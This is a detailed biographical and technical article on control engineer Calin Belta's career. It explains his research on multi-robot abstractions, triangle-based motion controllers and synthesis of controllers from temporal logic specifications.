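# Calin Belta: career and research in robotics, control and formal methods

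## Education, appointments and honours

Calin Belta is a Romanian-American control engineer. He researches mathematical guarantees for the behaviour of robots, driverless cars and other machines, and sometimes of living cells. He holds the Brendan Iribe Endowed Professorship at the University of Maryland, College Park, with appointments in both computer science and electrical and computer engineering. He is also a research professor in the College of Engineering at Boston University, where he spent almost two decades. Boston University's profile *Calin Belta, PhD* (2023, revised July 2026) lists both posts as current.

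Control engineers design rules that make a machine behave as intended. Many times a second, a car's cruise control measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver chose, and adjusts the throttle. Engineers call this feedback control because the measurement feeds back into the input. The numbers that describe the machine at one moment are its state (for a robot, typically position and speed), and the rule that sets the inputs from the measured state is the controller. The state x changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x, u), where u stands for the inputs and the function f for the physics. A controller is a function k that sets u = k(x).

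Computer scientists developed formal methods to address a different worry, whether a program or chip can ever do something its designers did not intend. An engineer first writes the requirement, called the specification, in an unambiguous formal language. For example, the requirement might be that a delivery robot must keep returning to its charger and never enter a stairwell. Verification checks every possible run of a model of the system against the specification, while testing checks only some. Synthesis starts from the specification and constructs a controller that satisfies it. In a 2017 interview for IEEE Control Systems' *IEEE People in Control*, Belta said that researchers had studied verification extensively for 30 years and had only recently turned to synthesis, the subject of much of his own work.

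In Boston University's *Calin Belta*, an older profile, he observes that control theorists ask simple questions about complex models, such as systems of differential equations. They ask whether a system returns to its operating point after a small push (stability), whether its state stays inside a given set (invariance), and whether the inputs can drive it wherever the engineer wants (controllability). Computer scientists working in formal methods ask much richer questions, often in temporal logic, a family of languages for requirements about order and timing, but they apply them to simple models: finite graphs whose nodes are a program's states and whose arrows are its possible steps. Belta's group builds computational tools for problems that combine complex dynamics with rich specifications. His current profile, University of Maryland's *Belta, Calin*, adds machine learning to the fields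 that the group wants to connect.

Many of these systems are hybrid, meaning they combine continuous motion with discrete switches between modes. A car with an automatic gearbox is hybrid because its speed varies smoothly while its gear changes in steps. Boston University's *Calin Belta, PhD* lists mobile robots and biochemical networks as further examples.

Other researchers saw the gap before Belta did. According to HSCC (2020, revised 2025), the conference on Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control grew out of the work of two groups who were closing it from opposite sides. At the end of the 1980s, verification researchers began adding clocks to their discrete models, and later added more complicated continuous dynamics. Control researchers wanted verification techniques for systems that their traditional models did not cover. The first HSCC workshop took place at Berkeley in 1998, when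 Belta was still a master's student in Louisiana. The gap was already well known when he joined in, so any claim for his work has to rest on the methods.

### Education

Belta attended a Romanian high school that specialised in mathematics and informatics. He wrote Fortran programs there by punching each line onto a card, then waited for the results of the whole deck. In the 2017 interview he credits this slow process for his liking for clean code and, later, his interest in formal methods. Unsure whether to become a mathematician or an engineer, he spent a year studying both automatic control at the Gheorghe Asachi Technical University of Iași and mathematics at the city's Alexandru Ioan Cuza University. A second-semester course in control theory helped him decide, because it was the first time he had seen mathematics applied.

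He graduated as valedictorian in 1995 and taught at the technical university as an assistant professor until 1997. Sources differ on how many master's degrees he took there. The author biographies at the end of Belta and Kumar's *Abstraction and Control for Groups of Robots* (2004) and Kloetzer and Belta's *Temporal Logic Planning and Control of Robotic Swarms by Hierarchical Abstractions* (2007) mention one, in control and computer science. Fuller accounts add another in control systems, which some date to 1996 and others to 1997.

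Belta received a Fulbright study award in 1997, the year he moved to Louisiana State University in Baton Rouge. He worked in its control systems laboratory and earned a master's degree in electrical engineering in 1999. He then spent four years at the University of Pennsylvania and its GRASP (General Robotics, Automation, Sensing and Perception) Laboratory, earning a master's degree in 2001 and a doctorate in 2003, both in mechanical engineering. The roboticist Vijay Kumar supervised his doctoral thesis, *Geometric Methods for Multi-Robot Planning and Control*.

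Belta studied optimal control as an undergraduate, then bifurcations (sudden changes in a system's behaviour as a parameter varies), and was fascinated by differential geometry when he arrived at Penn. He came to formal methods last, and names the control theorist George Pappas, who sat on his thesis committee, as the greatest influence, along with the computer scientist Rajeev Alur and Paulo Tabuada, a colleague in the laboratory. He told IEEE Control Systems that he was "completely converted" to formal methods by the time he had his own research programme.

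### Appointments

Belta's first American faculty post was at Drexel University in Philadelphia, where he was an assistant professor of mechanical engineering from 2003 to 2005. His biography from that period lists biomolecular networks and synthetic biology alongside robot formations and hybrid systems. He took up biology early in his career, and GRASP Lab's *Calin Belta* includes papers on modelling biomolecular networks among his publications. Such networks suit hybrid models because concentrations in a cell change continuously while genes switch on and off.

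Boston University hired him in 2005 as an assistant professor of manufacturing engineering. He became an associate professor and then, in 2015, a full professor, and he eventually held appointments in mechanical engineering, systems engineering, electrical and computer engineering, and bioinformatics. He directed the university's Hybrid and Networked Systems (HyNeSs) Lab and was the founding director of the BU Robotics Lab, which the College of Engineering described as new in March 2016. Belta says he became more interested in experiments later in his career, and that he and his students spend much of their time understanding the physical limits of real robots.

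In 2016 Belta became the first Tegan Family Distinguished Faculty Fellow. The fellowship honours tenured mid-career engineers for research, teaching and service, according to Boston University's *Congratulations to Calin Belta, Inaugural Holder of the Tegan Family Distinguished Faculty Fellowship*. The university set its term at five years, though career records list him with a Tegan title through to 2024.

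At the time of the award, other researchers had cited his papers more than 4,000 times. He and the synthetic biologist Douglas Densmore had just won a $4.5 million grant for research on cyber-physical systems, in which computers and physical processes interact. They planned to engineer bacterial or mammalian cells to behave in specified ways and use a fleet of micro-robots to herd those cells into working together.

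Belta's teaching also counted towards the fellowship. He had helped change how the college taught its compulsory linear algebra course, and in 2017 he was teaching that course to first-year engineers alongside a graduate course on hybrid systems. The first-year students sometimes doubted that they needed the mathematics, so he took them to the laboratory, where graduate students used moving robots to show what stability and controllability mean. He told IEEE Control Systems that teaching was his main reason for being in academia.

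Between 2019 and 2021 he also worked for Motional, a company that develops driverless cars. He left his Boston professorship for Maryland at the start of 2024. The University of Maryland's *Dr. Calin Belta Joins ECE* (2024) announced the move on 18 January, along with a joint appointment in the computer science department. Brendan Iribe, a Maryland alumnus who co-founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, established Belta's chair, and the State of Maryland supports it through the Maryland E-Nnovation Initiative. The university reserves the chair for experts in robotics, autonomy, artificial intelligence and machine learning. Belta also belongs to two university research units, the Maryland Robotics Center and the Institute for Systems Research.

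Calin Belta has continued his biological work there. His website lists a National Science Foundation grant from September 2024, with partners at MIT, the University of Chicago and the University of Delaware, to build neuronal networks from gene circuits inside non-brain organoids (small laboratory-grown tissues). In May 2024 he was due to teach a week-long course in Leuven on formal methods in control design with the control theorist Antoine Girard, and a year later he was general chair of the Maryland Robotics Center's symposium.

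### Honours and editorial work

| Year | Honour | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | CAREER Award, National Science Foundation | Planning and control of large robot swarms |
| 2008 | Young Investigator Award, Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Research by a scientist early in a career |
| 2016 | Tegan Family Distinguished Faculty Fellow, Boston University | Research, teaching and service |
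| 2017 | Fellow of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body | "Contributions to automated control synthesis and robot motion planning and control" |
| 2017 | Outstanding Paper Award, *IEEE Transactions on Control of Network Systems* | A 2016 paper on controlling traffic networks |
| 2019–2023 | Distinguished Lecturer, IEEE Control Systems Society | Lectures on behalf of the society |
| 2024 | Keynote speaker, IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation, Yokohama | Invited address |
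| 2025 | Test-of-Time Award, HSCC | A 2006 paper with Marius Kloetzer on computing controllers from temporal logic |

Belta was a finalist for the best student paper award at the 2001 IEEE robotics conference and for the best paper award at a 2002 American Society of Mechanical Engineers conference on design engineering. In 2004 he won the best paper award at the International Conference on Systems Biology.

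The CAREER award is a research grant for junior faculty. In his abstract, which Grantome reproduces, Belta proposed to control teams of hundreds of cheap robots in two layers. One layer would reduce the swarm to a few essential features, and the other would turn the robots' surroundings into a finite graph that an algorithm can search. He also proposed two high-level languages, HILLS and LARAD, in which a person could state a task and have the computer plan the motion.

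Belta's own 2007 biography and the pages of both universities date this award to 2005. The 2017 interview gives 2003, but it also wrongly places Iași in Bulgaria, so 2005 is the safer date.

IEEE Fellow is the most selective of the general honours. IEEE caps each year's new Fellows at 0.1% of its voting members, and it elevated 299 people in Belta's year (IEEE, 2017). The IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *2017 IEEE RAS Fellow Class Announced* gives the same wording for his citation. It adds that the Control Systems Society evaluated the nomination, although half of the citation is about robots.

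The IEEE Control Systems Society lists the traffic paper's four authors as Samuel Coogan, Ebru Aydin Gol (a former doctoral student of Belta's), Murat Arcak and Belta, in that order. Coogan received the prize at the society's main conference in Melbourne in December 2017, according to Georgia Tech's *Coogan Receives IEEE Best Paper Award* (2017). "Best Paper" and "Outstanding Paper" refer to the same award.

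Of these awards, the HSCC prize is probably the best evidence of lasting influence. The CAREER and Young Investigator awards recognized a young researcher's promise, and the traffic paper won within about a year of publication. The HSCC judges could consider nearly twenty years of later work. In 2025 they could choose any paper from the conference's editions up to 2015, and HSCC asked them to pick the most visionary and impactful one, considering whether it had opened new directions of research. The prize is a modest $1,500 from Toyota.

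Belta has been an associate editor of the *SIAM Journal on Control and Optimization* and of *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, and he is series editor of the MIT Press books on cyber-physical systems. For the IEEE Control Systems Society, he chaired the technical committee on systems biology and a working group on biological networks. The CSAuthors entry *Calin Belta* lists at least 303 papers between 2001 and 2025.

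### The research group

Most of those papers have students or postdoctoral researchers as co-authors. The *People* page of Calin Belta's website lists 41 former group members, about two-thirds of them doctoral students, with the years each spent there. By those dates, four of them were in the group in 2006, twelve in 2012 and seventeen in 2016. The page also lists eleven current members: eight doctoral students and three postdoctoral researchers. Five of the doctoral students are at Boston University and the other six current members are at Maryland, so Belta's research professorship at Boston is more than a courtesy title.

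The list of former members still lists Wei Xiao as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and Max Cohen as one at Caltech, but news items on Calin Belta's website report that both found faculty positions in spring 2025. Xiao was to start at Worcester Polytechnic Institute that autumn, and Cohen accepted an offer from North Carolina State University.

Others went into academia earlier, and their ranks may have changed since Belta last updated the page. Morteza Lahijanian is a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, and Kevin Leahy is a professor at Worcester Polytechnic. Derya Aksaray was a postdoctoral researcher in the group from 2014 to 2016 and is an associate professor at Northeastern University. Kloetzer, the earliest student on the list, did his doctorate from 2004 to 2008 and is now a professor at the technical university in Iași where he and Belta took their first degrees.

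## Doctoral research at Penn: describing many robots by a few variables

A team of robots can carry out an instruction such as "gather in front of the tunnel" in infinitely many ways. Belta's 2003 thesis presents two methods for choosing among them. The first, for small teams, selects the motion that uses the least energy, and the second, for large teams, describes the whole team by a few numbers and controls only those. His committee included his supervisor, Kumar, as well as Pappas, Naomi Leonard and Jim Ostrowski.

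### Saving energy with one body or a few

The thesis begins with a single rigid body, such as a satellite, that has to move from one position and orientation to another. The optimal path for the centre of mass is simply a straight line at constant speed, but the rotation is harder to plan. Engineers write a rotation as a 3 × 3 matrix, and the point halfway along a straight line between two rotation matrices is generally not a rotation. Belta drew the straight line in the larger space of 3 × 3 matrices with positive determinant, then replaced each point on it with the nearest rotation.

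For a body with equal inertia about every axis, such as a cube, he proved that this method gives exactly the optimal path. The timing is wrong, however, because the body turns too slowly at the ends and too fast in the middle. For other bodies, the path is only approximate, and the error grows with the size of the turn. Belta estimated that computing a path of 100 points would take thousands of arithmetic operations, compared with millions for the standard iterative method.

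A further question is how strictly robots in formation should hold their distances from one another. Belta and Kumar (2002), in *Motion generation for groups of robots*, split the team's kinetic energy into the energy of the formation moving as a rigid body and the energy of relative motions that break the formation. In the thesis, a number α between 0 and 1 weights the formation-breaking part, 1 − α weights the rigid part, and the robots follow the paths that minimise the weighted total. With α near 1, they hold formation. At 0.5, each robot goes straight to its own destination, and near 0, they bunch together on the way and spread out again at the end.

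The equations become harder to solve with every added robot, so Belta expected this method to be useful only for small groups that must save fuel, such as satellites changing formation. Belta and Kumar's book chapter *Geometric Methods for Multirobot Optimal Motion Planning* presents the single-body and formation methods together.

### Five numbers for a team of any size

Other researchers already had methods for large teams, and two of the committee members had worked on them. Ostrowski and Kumar had studied formations in which some robots follow others. Leonard had used artificial forces that pull distant robots together and push close ones apart. *Abstraction and Control for Groups of Robots*, the 2004 journal version of this part of the thesis, lists drawbacks of both approaches. If a leader fails, every robot behind it is affected. Leonard's group had to limit the team's speed, because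 a robot that strayed too far would leave the region where their proof of convergence applied.

Belta and Kumar looked for an abstraction, a simpler model that keeps only the features the task needs. They required that the number of variables not depend on the number of robots, and that swapping two robots not change the variables' values. For robots on a flat floor, they chose five variables: two for the group's centroid, one for its orientation and two for its spread.

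Let N robots stand at the points q₁, …, q_N. The centroid μ is their average position:

μ = (1/N) Σ qᵢ

Let pᵢ and rᵢ be robot i's offsets from the centroid, measured along the floor's two fixed axes. The orientation θ is the direction in which the team is longest:

θ = ½ atan2(2 Σ pᵢrᵢ, Σ (pᵢ² − rᵢ²))

Here atan2(b, a) is the angle at which the point (a, b) lies as seen from the origin. Now turn the axes by θ, so that the first runs along the team and the second across it, and call the robot's offsets along these new axes xᵢ and yᵢ. The two spreads are

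s₁ = Σ xᵢ² / (N − 1) and s₂ = Σ yᵢ² / (N − 1)

A statistician would recognise s₁ and s₂ as the variances of the robots' positions along and across the team.

Four robots at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have their centroid at (0, 0). Every product pᵢrᵢ is zero and Σ (pᵢ² − rᵢ²) is 8 − 2 = 6, so θ = ½ atan2(0, 6) = 0. The spreads are s₁ = (4 + 4)/3 = 8/3 and s₂ = (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. This description reduces the robots' eight coordinates to five numbers, and it would also reduce the 200 coordinates of 100 robots to five.

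### From the five numbers back to the robots

The abstraction is only useful if a desired change in the five numbers can be turned into a velocity for each robot. Many sets of velocities would produce the same change. Belta chose the set with the smallest sum of squares. If q lists all the robots' coordinates, a lists the five numbers, and the matrix J says how a responds to small changes in q, the choice is

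dq/dt = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ da/dt

This looks like a calculation over the whole team, but it separates into one short formula per robot. Suppose the operator wants the centroid to move with velocity (m₁, m₂), measured along and across the team, the orientation to turn at rate ω, and the spreads to grow at rates g₁ and g₂. Robot i then moves at

- m₁ + (g₁/2s₁) xᵢ + κω yᵢ along the team, and
- m₂ + (g₂/2s₂) yᵢ + κω xᵢ across it, where κ = (s₁ − s₂)/(s₁ + s₂).

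A robot can compute this from its own position and the five numbers, without knowing how many other robots there are or where they are.

In the example, suppose the operator asks for s₁ to grow at 8/3 per second and for nothing else to change. Then g₁/2s₁ = ½, so the robots at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) move outwards at speed 1 and the other two stay still. Now suppose the operator asks for an anticlockwise turn at a rate of 1. Since κ = 0.6, the robot at (2, 0) moves up at 1.2 and the robot at (0, 1) moves right at 0.6, although in a rigid turn the second robot would move left. The team's outline turns while the robots slide past one another inside it. Their squared speeds add up to 3.6, compared with 10 for the rigid turn.

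To reach a target, the operator sets each rate in proportion to the remaining gap, for example ω = k(θ_target − θ) with k positive. Belta proved that the five numbers then converge to their targets and that every robot's position stays bounded. The formulas fail if all the robots stand on one line, because s₂ is then zero and the command divides by zero. They also fail if the two spreads are equal, because the team then has no longest direction and θ is undefined. For tasks where orientation does not matter, Belta gives a simpler version with three numbers, two for the centroid and one for the spread.

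All the robots undergo the same stretching, shearing and shifting, so two that start at different points can never meet. *Abstraction and Control for Groups of Robots* presents this as a guarantee against collisions, but it holds only for robots without size. Real robots could touch as the team contracts and the gaps between them shrink. A robot that breaks down and stops moving will usually keep the team from reaching its targets, so the authors propose that it report the fault and that the team's five numbers then be calculated from the other robots alone.

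### The tunnel and the trucks

To steer a team through a tunnel, the operator has to know how much room the team takes up, and can calculate this from the five numbers in two ways. All the robots are certain to lie within a rectangle with sides 2√((N − 1)s₁) and 2√((N − 1)s₂). This holds however the robots are scattered, but the rectangle becomes much larger than necessary as N grows. If the positions follow a normal distribution, about 99% of the robots lie inside an ellipse with half-axes √(9.21 s₁) and √(9.21 s₂), whatever the size of the team. For 100 robots, the rectangle has almost eleven times the area of the box that just fits around the ellipse. The commands preserve a normal distribution, so the robots only need to be normally distributed at the start.

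Belta simulated 100 robots passing through a tunnel in three stages. They first gathered at the entrance in an ellipse with half-axes of 10 and 1.8 units, then moved through with the ellipse's shape and orientation fixed, and finally spread out on the far side. The ellipse covered 99 of the robots, and the operator had to accept that the other one might be lost. When every robot had to get through, Belta used the rectangle instead, with a team of ten. The simulated robots were points that could reach any velocity instantly, so these runs test the mathematics but provide little evidence about how hardware would perform.

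Belta ran the hardware test on five one-tenth-scale radio-controlled monster trucks, each carrying a laptop. The formulas sometimes require sideways motion, which a truck cannot produce, so he applied them to a reference point a little ahead of the truck's centre. The truck can move that point in any direction by driving and steering together.

In one experiment, the trucks started almost in a line, moved their centroid about two units and turned the team's orientation by roughly 86 degrees, while the controller did not change the spreads. In the other, they expanded from a small circle, raising each spread from 0.07 to 0.61 without moving the centroid. Belta reports that the quantities meant to stay constant did so in both experiments, though he documents the expansion with four photographs and no plotted data.

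These experiments did not test the most attractive claim, that each robot can manage with its own measurements and five broadcast numbers. The trucks could not work out their own positions indoors, so an overhead camera located them, and a central computer calculated the five numbers and sent them out along with each truck's position. Belta says that this differs from the design in the thesis. The message to each robot stays small as the team grows, but even the intended design has a central observer that sees every robot, a role that Belta and Kumar planned to give to a blimp with a camera. Belta also simulated a version in which robots use only their neighbours' positions, and the team still reached the desired values.

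A second limit is that the five numbers don't describe how the robots are spread within the ellipse. Two teams can have the same ellipse while one covers it evenly and the other crowds around the middle, which matters if the robots are sensors meant to cover an area. Belta suggested adding a variable for how peaked the distribution is, though this would make the controller more complicated and less robust. Another option was to use the motions that leave the five numbers unchanged, since 100 robots have 195 independent motions of this kind at any moment. A later paper by Belta, Pereira and Kumar, *Abstraction and Control for Swarms of Robots*, extended the method to robots that, like the trucks, cannot move in every direction.

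### Cutting a room into triangles

Belta chose the three stages of the tunnel simulation himself, but in a building full of obstacles, an engineer would want a computer to choose the route. *Discrete Abstractions for Robot Motion Planning and Control in Polygonal Environments* (Belta, Isler and Pappas, 2005) made that possible for a single robot. Volkan Isler had been in the same laboratory as Belta.

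They start from a room with straight walls and straight-sided obstacles, and divide the free floor into triangles. Each triangle becomes a node in a graph, and an edge joins two nodes if their triangles share a side. A route is a list of neighbouring triangles, which an ordinary graph search can find. Belta, Bicchi and colleagues (2007), in *Symbolic Planning and Control of Robot Motion*, mention choosing the route by distance travelled or closeness to obstacles. The triangle paper leaves this choice to a separate planner and proves that the robot can follow any route it receives.

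The proof uses an affine controller, meaning that the robot's velocity at position x is Ax + b for a fixed matrix A and vector b. The velocity at any point in a triangle is then a weighted average of the velocities at its three corners, so an engineer can control the robot throughout the triangle by choosing those three velocities.

To send the robot out through a chosen side, all three arrows must point at least partly towards that side, and none may point out across either of the others. Averages of the arrows also have both properties, so wherever the robot starts, it keeps moving towards the chosen side, cannot leave through another, and exits in finite time. To keep the robot in the last triangle, no arrow may point out of it. For example, each corner's arrow could point to the triangle's centre c. The controller is then k(x) = c − x, scaled down if necessary to stay within the speed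 limit, and the robot settles at c.

Each triangle needs at most four controllers, one to keep the robot inside and one to move it into each neighbouring triangle. Belta and colleagues proved that such affine controllers exist for every triangulation if and only if the robot can move in all directions, however slowly. Finding them requires solving only linear inequalities, which takes much less computation than solving the differential equation that the closest earlier method needed. The robot's velocity can also change smoothly from one triangle to the next, unless the route turns more than 180 degrees around a single corner, in which case the velocity has to change abruptly somewhere.

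The guarantee holds only if the map is correct and nothing in the room moves. The method treats the robot as a point, so for a real robot the engineer first has to enlarge the obstacles. The authors tested the method in simulation on a wheeled robot, again steering a reference point ahead of its centre.

Both methods are abstractions. The five numbers describe the group without tracking individual robots. They are still continuous, with infinitely many possible values, so an engineer controls them with the usual tools of control theory. The triangle method tracks an individual robot but records only which triangle it is in. This gives a finite transition system, a graph whose nodes are regions and whose arrows are possible moves, which a computer can search exhaustively. The robot can carry out every path in the graph, and every motion these controllers produce follows a path in the graph,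 a relationship computer scientists call bisimilarity. Belta, Isler and Pappas started with the graph and built controllers to match it, whereas earlier researchers had usually started with a continuous system and kept subdividing its states until a graph matched it.

According to Fainekos, Girard and colleagues (2009), Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas combined those controllers with similar ones from another group in 2005 to plan robot motion from temporal logic. Belta and Kloetzer combined the two abstractions in *Temporal Logic Planning and Control of Robotic Swarms by Hierarchical Abstractions*. They described a swarm by a few numbers for its position and size, then used those numbers to plan how it should move among the obstacles.

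## Boston University: computing controllers from temporal logic

The triangle method lets a robot follow any route through a building, but someone has to choose the route. At Boston University, Belta and Kloetzer had a computer work out both the route and the controllers from a requirement written in linear temporal logic (LTL). Computer scientists use LTL to specify programs and digital circuits.

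### Writing the requirement

An LTL formula starts from basic statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "the robot is at the charger". The user joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and operators about time:

- φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ becomes true at some point and φ is true at every step before that.
- F φ ("eventually") means that φ is true now or at some later step.
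- G φ ("always") means that φ is true now and at every later step.

The operators can be nested. G F φ means that φ is true infinitely often, because at every step φ is true either then or later. F G φ means that φ eventually becomes true and stays true. For the delivery robot that must keep returning to its charger and never enter a stairwell, the formula is G F charger ∧ G ¬stairwell.

Belta and Sadraddini (2019), in *Formal Methods for Control Synthesis*, give an example that needs "until". A drone must keep taking photos, and must upload each one before taking the next:

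G F photo ∧ G (photo → (photo U (¬photo U upload)))

The second half says that whenever the drone is taking a photo, it finishes and then takes no more until it has uploaded.

Standard LTL also has a "next" operator. Kloetzer and Belta left it out because a machine that moves continuously has no next moment. They recorded only the order in which the machine visits regions.

### From the formula to a controller

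*A Fully Automated Framework for Control of Linear Systems from LTL Specifications* (Kloetzer and Belta, 2006) presents a method for linear systems, whose state x changes at the rate dx/dt = Ax + b + Bu. A and B are fixed matrices, b is a fixed vector, and the inputs u have limits. Such a system may drift even when its inputs are zero, unlike the robot in the triangle method.

The first step is to divide the state space into regions with flat sides. The basic statements in the formula are linear inequalities, and each one splits the space in two along a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. All the points in a region satisfy the same inequalities, so they are interchangeable in evaluating the formula.

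The computer then draws an arrow from one region to its neighbour if some controller can force the crossing from every starting point in the region. It checks this at the corners, as in the triangle method. Let nᵢ be the direction pointing straight out through side i. To drive the machine out through side 1, the computer needs an allowed input u at each corner v such that the velocity w = Av + b + Bu satisfies

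n₁ · w > 0, and nᵢ · w < 0 for every other side i that meets at v.

These are linear inequalities in u, which a computer can check quickly. If they have a solution, the computer divides the region into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and blends the corner inputs across each one. A similar test, which allows no exit through any side, shows whether a controller can keep the machine in the region forever. The test for crossings comes from earlier work by Luc Habets and Jan van Schuppen.

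Suppose a machine moves along a line at speed x + u, where x is its position and u is a control between −2 and 2. Region A runs from 0 to 1, B from 1 to 3, and C from 3 to 4. An arrow runs from B to C, since u = 1 moves the machine right from anywhere in B. No arrow runs from C to B, because at x = 3 the rightward drift is stronger than any control, leaving a speed of at least 3 − 2 = 1.

In the third step, the computer turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite graph that moves between its states as it reads an infinite sequence of regions one at a time. It accepts the sequence if it can pass through a designated "accepting" state infinitely often. The delivery robot's formula needs only two states, "just charged", which is accepting, and "waiting". Reading the charger moves the automaton to "just charged", and reading any other permitted region moves it to "waiting". Neither state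 has a transition for a stairwell, so the automaton rejects any sequence that contains one.

The computer combines the two graphs into a product. Each node pairs a region with an automaton state, and an arrow joins two nodes when both graphs allow the move. The computer searches this product for a path to an accepting node, followed by a loop back to that node. If any acceptable infinite path exists, one of this form does too, so a finite list can describe endless behaviour. Model-checking software runs nearly the same search to verify programs, but it looks for a violation, so it uses the automaton for the opposite of the requirement.

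Finally, the computer assembles the controllers for the crossings on the path. The machine applies each controller until it reaches the next region, then switches to the next one. It has to keep track of its place on the path because it may have to leave the same region by different exits at different times.

### The worked example

The paper's main example has two state variables and two inputs, each between −2 and 2. The task comes from robot motion planning: visit three regions r₁, r₂ and r₃ in order, infinitely often, and always avoid three obstacles o₁, o₂ and o₃. The formula is

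G ( F (r₁ ∧ F (r₂ ∧ F r₃)) ∧ ¬(o₁ ∨ o₂ ∨ o₃) )

This is weaker than the description in words because it doesn't enforce an order. If a path visits all three regions infinitely often in any order, every visit to r₁ is still followed by a later visit to r₂, and then by a later visit to r₃. A user who wanted a strict order would have to add "until" conditions that rule out visits at the wrong time. The method guarantees only that the machine satisfies the formula, so mistakes in translating the user's intention into LTL carry over into the machine's behavior.

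Ten inequalities define the targets and obstacles. They have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of true and false, but ten lines can cut a plane into at most 56 pieces, and here they produced 33 regions inside the boundary. A computer with a 2.66 GHz Pentium 4 built the graph of regions in about 0.9 seconds and a nine-state automaton in 2.2 seconds, and took about 11 seconds to find the paths.

From one starting region, the path crosses two regions and then repeats a loop of 14 steps. The loop passes through region 23 three times, leaving for region 20 the first time, region 31 the second and region 26 the third. It also passes through r₂ again on its way back from r₃ to r₁, which the formula allows.

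Kloetzer and Belta also tried a system with four state variables and 15 inequalities. It had 295 regions, about nine times as many as the first example, and building the graph took 68 seconds, about 75 times as long.

### What the method guarantees

When the search succeeds, every trajectory that begins in the starting regions it returns satisfies the formula and never leaves the outer boundary. This is a proof about the model, so it applies to a real machine only as far as the linear equations describe that machine.

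A suitable controller may exist even when the search fails. Kloetzer and Belta give three reasons, one of which is that the method needs a controller that works from every point in a region, even if the machine will start at only one. In the example on the line, B has no arrow to A because a machine near x = 3 cannot turn back, but a machine at x = 1.5 can reach A with u = −2. Cutting B again at 1.9 would give its left part an arrow to A, but would also add one more region.

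The method also considers only affine controllers. For regions with more corners than a triangle, the corner test is sufficient but not necessary, so a controller may exist even where the test fails. Dividing the regions into triangles would solve this problem, but Kloetzer and Belta knew of no way to triangulate in more than two dimensions while respecting the boundaries in the formula. A standard subdivision of the four-dimensional example would also have produced 17,509 pieces instead of 295. Working with whole regions has the added advantage that the controller tolerates some error in measuring the state.

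Much of the framework already existed. In 2003, Tabuada and Pappas had shown that, for suitable discrete-time linear systems, a finite graph can capture everything an LTL formula requires. They proved that controllers could be computed but gave no formulas for them. The 2005 planner by Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas worked only in two dimensions and needed the space to be triangulated in advance. Kloetzer and Belta handled drift, limits on the inputs and any number of dimensions, and their software, LTLCon, divided up the space automatically. The contribution that HSCC honoured in 2025 was therefore more a working procedure for turning a formula into a controller than a new idea about logic.

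The journal version appeared in 2008. Jana Tumova, a roboticist who has written papers with Belta, lists it among the "seminal works" of formal synthesis, along with a 2009 paper by Kress-Gazit and colleagues. Several groups were already working on such methods, and Belta, Pappas and four others had surveyed them in *Symbolic Planning and Control of Robot Motion* (2007). The survey covers methods that divide up the robot's surroundings and methods that build its motion from a fixed set of manoeuvres.

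### When one input can lead to several regions

Few machines are linear over their whole range. Belta's group therefore moved on to piecewise affine systems, which follow a different linear rule in each region:

x(t + 1) = Aᵢx(t) + Bᵢu(t) + cᵢ when x(t) is in region i.

With enough regions, such a model can approximate nonlinear behaviour as closely as an engineer likes.

The group also assumed that the controller can detect only which region the machine is in. The controller must then apply the same input everywhere in a region, and that input may send different points to different regions. The search for a path therefore becomes a game. At each step the controller picks an input, an imaginary opponent picks one of the regions it can lead to, and the controller has to satisfy the formula whatever the opponent does. To find the nodes from which the controller can force a visit to a target,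 the computer works backwards from the target. It adds every node with an input whose possible outcomes all lie in the set so far, and repeats this until there are no more nodes to add.

A game needs a deterministic automaton, which has only one possible move for each region it reads. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some requirements, including F G φ, and an earlier method by Kloetzer and Belta excluded these. In 2010, *A Symbolic Approach to Controlling Piecewise Affine Systems*, by Tůmová, Yordanov and colleagues, handled these requirements by using Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has pairs of state sets and accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, it visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often. Rabin automata can express all of LTL, but their size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

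Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues (2012), in *Temporal Logic Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, tested the full method on a simulated pair of connected water tanks. The sensors could detect only which of seven bands each tank's water level was in, which gave 7 × 7 = 49 regions. The requirement was that whenever the second tank was empty, it would eventually fill up.

Water rising slowly through a band may still be in it after one time step, so the graph has an arrow from that region back to itself. The imaginary opponent could follow this arrow forever, although real water would eventually leave the band. The method identifies the inputs that always push the state in some common direction, so that it must leave the region in finite time, and bars the opponent from using those arrows endlessly. With this correction, the computer found a controller for 48 of the 49 regions, compared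 with only 20 without it.

The book *Formal Methods for Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (Belta, Yordanov and Gol, 2017) brought this line of work together for readers with no background in either field. Boyan Yordanov, like Gol, had worked on these methods at Boston University. In *Mathematical Reviews*, Martin Lange judged that the book could serve as a textbook for a specialised graduate course.

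### Too many regions

The method's main practical limit is the number of regions. If an engineer divides each of N state variables into seven bands, the grid has 7ᴺ regions, so two water tanks give 49 and ten give more than 280 million. Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of variables first, an approach similar to Belta's work on robot teams. A drone with four rotors has 12 state variables, but its position and heading, and their rates of change, determine all 12, so an engineer can divide a four-dimensional space instead.

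The optimization methods that Belta and Sadra Sadraddini reviewed in 2019 avoid regions altogether. The computer treats the machine's states and inputs at each future time step as unknown numbers and solves for all of them at once. The requirement becomes a set of constraints on those numbers. Suppose a formula contains the statement x ≥ 5. For each time step, the computer adds an unknown z that must be 0 or 1, along with the constraint

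x − 5 + M(1 − z) ≥ 0

where M is a large number, say 100. If z = 1, x must be at least 5. If z = 0, x need only be at least −95, which is no restriction in practice. Further constraints combine the z's. For "φ and ψ", the combined z can be no larger than either part, and for "φ or ψ" it can be no larger than their sum. "Always" is a long "and" over time steps, and "eventually" is a long "or". Sertac Karaman and colleagues developed this translation for LTL over a limited time, and Vasumathi Raman and colleagues extended it to signal temporal logic, which has explicit time limits.

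The number of binary variables grows only in proportion to the number of statements and time steps, and adding state variables does not multiply it. For a requirement with a time limit, the computer finds a solution whenever the model has one. It can also find the solution that uses the least energy, whereas the grid limits the precision of a region-based method.

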